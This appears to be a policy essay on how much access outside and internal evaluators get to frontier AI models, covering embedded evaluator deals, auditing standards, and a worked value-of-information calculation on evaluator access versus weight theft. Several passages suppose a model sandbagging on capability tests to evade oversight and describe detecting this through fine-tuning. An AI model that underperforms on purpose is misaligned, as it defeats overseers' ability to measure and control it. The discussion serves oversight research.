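Time-bound access addresses the risk that a login still works after an evaluation ends. Least privilege is harder to apply to safety research because an assessor often can't say in advance what she will need. If she finds a strange result and needs to examine the training data, a company that sticks to her original permissions will cut the inquiry short. It would be better to have someone who can widen her access within a day and record the reason.

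All these controls take staff time, and companies may give this as a reason for granting less access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation, and that common standards would reduce the time spent negotiating terms.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for describing such arrangements. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL), based on what the company lets the assessor access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL), based on how much confidence an audit supports.

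| Level | What the assessor gets | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Basic assurance, for a minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | More targeted tests, for a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment, for a step-change in capability or a release that depends on the results |
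| AAL-1 | Roughly what the best current assessments get | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | A view of risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access than is yet feasible | Fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems and processes |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access, also not yet feasible | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company |

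The access and assurance scales do not correspond because an assessor with deep access can still be badly deceived. Suppose a company lets her fine-tune a model freely but gives her a weaker version than the one its own staff use. She would have white-box access, but her conclusions would be about the wrong model. To prevent this, she also needs evidence about the company, which the higher assurance levels add.

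Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access. Their options range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an assessor could run tests prepared in advance but would have little time to design new ones or fix any that failed.

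Brundage and colleagues want auditing to continue after the first report, with periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Contributors from METR and Apollo Research, which might do such audits, helped with the paper, so its call for more audits is unsurprising, though its claim that the top two levels are not yet feasible goes against their interest.

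### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can follow a company's decisions as well as test its models. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation. The first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model during training, speak to staff directly and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

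Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter that set minimum conditions for independence. The letter said evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would fail the first condition if much of that work involved Anthropic or its rivals. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture was to work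 with other developers too.

A dispute soon arose over what these evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

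The terms Anthropic announced with METR on October 15 were much better than those reports suggested. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report (Soni, in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*).

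Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits to METR. The restriction on architecture could affect METR's conclusions, because how much a model can reason between one visible word and the next depends partly on its architecture. METR would have to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority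 and a bank can't choose or remove them.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside assessors would get "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

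Apollo's access terms are the most detailed of those published. Six of its researchers are to spend four months at OpenAI, assessing whether training gave models a reason to work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. This table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
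| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Anything it withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
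| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

OpenAI's terms also restrict how Apollo can use what employees tell it. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but to get confirmation Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, which might identify the employee.

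The other agreements are narrower still. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

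Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The article cites METR's view that people running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

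This is much more access than a customer gets, and it includes training data and checkpoints, but the critics are right that it is not employee-like. It may be enough to answer Apollo's question about training incentives, though probably not a question about what worries OpenAI's staff.

### Safety staff inside the company

A company can use the same arrangements for its own safety researchers, who don't need the weights on their laptops either and may leave for a rival. A restricted interface would be especially useful when the company compartmentalizes its projects. A researcher without clearance for a project could query the new model, read its reasoning and submit fine-tuning jobs without learning how her colleagues had trained it. She could then offer a second opinion, which strict compartmentalization would prevent.

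An overseer can't investigate everything just by using the model. To find out whether training put pressure on the model's chain of thought, someone has to read the training records. The company should clear at least a few safety researchers for every project, and they should not all report to the person running it.

An outsider with the same access as a company's risk assessment teams faces the same restrictions as those teams. Anthropic's promise to METR is therefore valuable only if Anthropic's own teams can see what they need.

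Safety staff also need to know what they may tell an assessor. thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be reluctant to talk even to approved assessors. Written rules like Anthropic's list of excluded categories would help, because an employee could then answer a question without guessing whether she might be fired for it.

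### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time, but the Code does not specify what access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues explain that it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes, and they match these standards to their three access levels. On their reading, best practice is the lowest standard, so a company could meet it by letting evaluators query the model and telling them very little. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, asks for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying, which similarly leaves open what access is sufficient.

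The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a firmer power to evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This is a power to use the model, and the provision contains no mention of handing over the weights. An assessor that a company has turned away can't invoke the power, because it belongs to the Commission and its experts.

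In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use any. Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026. The one-page accord doesn't say how the reviews should work, as Reuters notes. The terms for outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore come mostly from private contracts. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

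### Who checks the specialist?

A director who can't fine-tune a model has to rely on a specialist who can. But the specialist's finding is metadata too, like management's records. If the board hired her because it couldn't rely on those records, it needs some reason to rely on her finding. Hiring someone to check her work would produce another record with the same problem.

The board could ask a second specialist to review the company's records, but she could not find a problem that they omit. Suppose each specialist has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious problem that the records reveal, and their errors are independent. Both would miss it only 4 percent of the time. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the records omit the problem, one specialist would miss it 28 percent of the time, and two would both miss it about 14 percent of the time. Adding more specialists to review the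 same records would never bring the figure below 10 percent. A second specialist would help the board more if she could collect her own evidence.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the value and limits of a second specialist. METR caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. In its pilot with four companies, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve good relations with them.

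The board can also choose the specialist and question her. Anthropic and OpenAI now decide who carries out their embedded reviews, and an executive making that choice can pick someone lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and they would let boards read the full audit report when the public gets a redacted one.

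A director who doesn't understand gradients can still ask the specialist useful questions, such as what they requested and didn't get, whom they wanted to interview, and what result would have changed their mind. The answers describe the investigation, which the director can judge much better than she can judge the model. This may not help if the specialist is sincerely mistaken, though, and a board with no technical members may prefer a confident specialist to a careful one.

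Dissenting reports are useful because an agreed summary can hide a disagreement. If one of five researchers thinks a model is sandbagging, the board should receive her reasons unedited by management. She should also name an experiment that would settle the question and estimate how long it would take. Directors who can't tell which side is right can still decide whether to delay a release by two weeks to find out. But people dissent only if they feel safe doing so. In their letter on embedded evaluators, the researchers ask for protection from retaliation, and internal staff need it even more because the company pays their salaries.

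Over time, a board can also compare a specialist's predictions with what happened. If she said in March that fine-tuning would not raise the score above 75, and another team reached 90 in June, a director needs no expertise to see that she was wrong. Predictions about catastrophes are harder to check, because a specialist who put the risk at 1 percent and one who put it at 10 percent will most likely both see nothing happen.

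## Weighing extra access against the risk of theft: a worked example

Letting an assessor experiment on a model adds some risk of theft, even if the weights never leave the company's servers. Whether the experiment is worth that risk depends on how much it would improve the overseer's decision. The standard measure of this improvement in decision theory is the value of information.

### The value of information

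The value of information is the expected result of the best action after seeing the evidence, minus the expected result of the best action without it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a formula for each of these, and in slightly simpler notation the difference is:

V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "the model is dangerous", and P(s) is the probability the overseer gives it before seeing the evidence. The letter a stands for an action, such as releasing the model, and U(a, s) is a score for how well that action turns out in state s. The letter e stands for a possible test result, P(e) is its probability, and P(s | e) is the probability she gives s after seeing that result. Σ means adding up over all the possibilities, and max means taking the action with the highest total.

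To get the second half of the formula, the overseer works out the average score of each action and takes the highest. For the first half, she does the same separately for each possible result, then averages these highest scores over the results.

I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, which Skyrms goes through, that V is never negative if the evidence is free. Someone who sees the result before choosing can still take the action she would have chosen without it, so she can't expect to do worse. V is zero if every result leads to the same action, so a fact that fails the counterfactual test has no value on this measure.

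The proof assumes that getting the evidence doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Letting assessors work on a model is much less drastic, but it can lead to a theft that would not otherwise have happened, so the board has to subtract that risk separately.

### One release decision

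All the numbers in this example are invented. A board can release a model or delay it, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a dangerous capability. Releasing a safe model gains 40, releasing a dangerous one loses 1,000, and delay scores 0 either way.

Without evidence, releasing the model has an expected score of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 36 − 100 = −64. Delaying scores 0, so the board delays.

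Now suppose the company's staff run a test and report the result. The test detects 80 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. These are the probabilities of the four possible combinations:

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Alarm | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

If there is an alarm, releasing the model would add 0.09 × 40 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 3.6 − 80 = −76.4 to the expected score, so the board delays, which adds 0. If there is no alarm, releasing it adds 0.81 × 40 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 32.4 − 20 = 12.4, so the board releases it. These amounts already include the probability of each result, so the expected score with the test is 0 + 12.4 = 12.4. Without the test, the board's best expected score was 0, so the reported test is worth 12.4.

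Now suppose assessors who can fine-tune the model would detect 95 percent of dangerous models, with the same false alarm rate. The chance that the model is dangerous and they miss it is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Releasing after no alarm now contributes 32.4 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 27.4. Releasing after an alarm would contribute 3.6 − 95 = −91.4, so the board still delays. Hands-on testing is therefore worth 27.4, 15 more than the reported test.

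Finally, suppose a theft of the weights would cause an average loss of 3,000, whether or not the board releases the model. If the assessors' access adds t to the probability of theft, the expected loss from access is 3,000t. This equals the gain of 15 when t = 0.005, or half a percentage point. If access adds only 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is 3 and the board is still 12 better off.

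Even if a board can't estimate how good the hands-on testing would be, it can calculate the most that testing could be worth. With a perfect test, the board would release every safe model and no dangerous ones, for an expected score of 0.9 × 40 = 36. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, which is about health research, calls the benefit of removing all uncertainty the expected value of perfect information. A board that already has the reported test could gain at most 36 − 12.4 = 23.6 from further evidence, so it should refuse any access that adds more than about 0.79 percentage points to the chance of theft.

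### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the model is sandbagging, and this cuts the reported test's detection rate to 30 percent. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test raises no alarm is then 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and releasing after no alarm would contribute 32.4 − 70 = −37.6. The board would delay release whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If fine-tuning still detects 95 percent, the whole 27.4 counts as a gain from hands-on testing, and the break-even rises to 27.4 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.91 percentage points.

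This assumes the board knows that the test has become this weak. If the board still believes the 80 percent figure, it will release the model when the test raises no alarm, expecting to gain 12.4 but losing 37.6 on average. It would have done better without the test. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about what an overseer should expect given her own probabilities, but it is a strong reason to find out how reliable a test is before relying on it.

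Hands-on testing can also be worth less than the reported test. If the assessors gave false alarms for 60 percent of safe models, their testing would be worth only 0.9 × 0.4 × 40 − 5 = 9.4, even though it would still catch more dangerous models than the reported test. Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the usual principle supports choosing free evidence over none, but doesn't support choosing more informative evidence over less informative evidence. Deeper access also doesn't always produce a better test. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors that, on one unfamiliar type of lie, did best with a summary of the model's output probabilities and slightly worse when its hidden layers were added.

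Since the board will delay after an alarm anyway, the company can reduce its exposure by giving assessors access only when the reported test raises no alarm, which happens 83 percent of the time. Suppose the assessors then catch three out of four of the dangerous models that the reported test missed, without adding false alarms. Overall detection is still 95 percent, but the company takes the extra risk less often, so the break-even for each round of access rises from 0.50 to about 0.60 points.

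Giving directors a copy of the weights that they can't test has no value, so no benefit offsets the added risk of theft. If each of nine directors had a copy, and each copy added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of theft, the expected loss would be 27, almost as much as the hands-on testing was worth.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows that the chance of a dangerous capability is 10 percent, and the answer depends heavily on it. This table keeps the other numbers from the original example and varies only that one:

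| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of reported test | Value of hands-on testing | Break-even added risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.10 points |
| 5% | 24.2 | 31.7 | 0.25 points |
| 10% | 12.4 | 27.4 | 0.50 points |
| 20% | 0 | 18.8 | 0.63 points |
| 40% | 0 | 1.6 | 0.05 points |

At 2 percent the board would release the model without any evidence, so the tests are useful only because they might stop the release. At 40 percent even hands-on testing can barely justify a release. A board that isn't sure of the probability can check both ends of its range. If the access adds 0.08 points to the risk of theft, for example, it is worth granting at any probability from 2 to 20 percent, so the board doesn't need to settle on one figure. However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people who have only a range, under the plausible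 existing theories of how they should decide.

The added risk of theft is at least as hard to estimate. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access would help a thief, but they don't give probabilities. A company could start with the risk from its own staff. Suppose 300 employees can already work with the weights, and the company puts the total chance of a theft through them at 6 percent. If each person adds the same risk, six assessors working under the same conditions would add about 0.12 percentage points. They might add more if their own organization is easier to break into, which is a good reason to check assessors' security before granting access, as Hurel and colleagues advise.

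Averages also don't show how the outcomes are spread. In a 1967 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Howard considers a company bidding for a contract without knowing the lowest rival bid. Learning that bid in advance would double the company's expected profit but raise its chance of a loss from zero to 1 in 16. Evidence also introduces a risk in the release example. Without it, the board delays and never releases a dangerous model, but it releases one 2 percent of the time with the reported test and 0.5 percent of the time with hands-on testing.

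A board that especially fears the worst outcomes should therefore not rely on the average. At the break-even point, hands-on testing lowers the chance of losing 1,000 by 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing 3,000 by 0.5 percentage points. The two changes cancel out in the expected loss, but such a board might still prefer to avoid the larger loss. Caution also makes it harder to compare different teams' requests for access. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, unless an organization is neutral about risk, evidence can rank differently by how much it raises expected utility than by the most the organization should pay for it.

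The scores also depend on whose losses the board counts. People outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. If the company counts only a tenth of that harm, releasing a dangerous model scores −100 instead of −1,000, and releasing without evidence has an expected score of 36 − 10 = 26. The gain from hands-on testing over the reported test then falls from 15 to 1.5. If the company still counts theft as a loss of 3,000, because a theft would hurt its own business, the break-even falls to 0.05 points. Such a company could sincerely conclude that access is too risky, even if access is well worth granting once everyone's losses are counted.

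On the other side, the calculation leaves out deterrence. Staff who know that somebody may fine-tune the model after them have a reason to test it more carefully. If this raised the detection rate of the reported test from 80 to 85 percent, the test would be worth 17.4 instead of 12.4, even for releases that nobody inspected.

The result also depends on who supplies the estimates. A board will probably blame its head of security for a theft but not for a dangerous release, so she has a reason to overestimate the risk of theft. Safety researchers who want access have a reason to overestimate what they would find. In the original example, a theft-risk estimate of 1 point would rule out hands-on testing, while 0.2 points would clearly favor it. The board could ask both sides for their estimates and supporting evidence before anyone works out the break-even.

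### An order of questions

Since most of these numbers will be guesses, an overseer may get more use from the reasoning than from the arithmetic. She should start with the evidence that exposes least and stop when further evidence wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the added risk. She could ask these questions in order:

1. What would I do now, and what answer would make me do something else? If no answer would, I don't need more evidence.
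2. Does the company already have a record of the answer? If so, I need the record and enough about how staff produced it to interpret it.
3. If I have reason to doubt the record, could I settle the doubt by questioning the people behind it or checking a sample that I choose?
4. If nobody knows the answer yet, what is the least access that would let somebody find out?
5. Who should do that work, and where, so that no copy leaves the company?
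6. Is the likely improvement in the decision worth the added risk? If not, can the company tighten the arrangement, or should I take the cautious action without the evidence?

Suppose a board has to decide whether 2,000 employees can start using a new model on Monday, three weeks before staff finish testing its hacking ability. The directors are inclined to agree, but they would postpone if the interim results were close to the company's limit, or restrict the model to a small group if it could reach the servers that hold the weights. The company has records of both, so a page or two summarizing them should be enough. If a director doubts that the model is unable to reach those servers, she can ask an internal auditor to check the permissions on a sample of accounts. The board can stop at the third question, and no director needs access to the model. If there are no interim results, the board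 can postpone until staff have some.

A safety researcher would need more access if she suspected that the same model was sandbagging on its hacking exercises. She would escalate the concern if the model could solve many more than the 62 exercises it solved in the test. No record shows how many it could solve, and the engineers can't tell her if they never looked for sandbagging. She would read the model's chain of thought first, because that exposes less than fine-tuning does, but finding no sign of sandbagging there wouldn't rule it out.

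She therefore needs to fine-tune the model on a few correctly solved exercises of the same kind, which she can do through a restricted interface. The added risk of theft is probably small because she already works at the company and the weights stay where they are. Before starting, she writes down that she will escalate if the score rises above 70. If it stays at 62, she has much less reason to suspect sandbagging on those exercises, though she has learned little about the model's other abilities.
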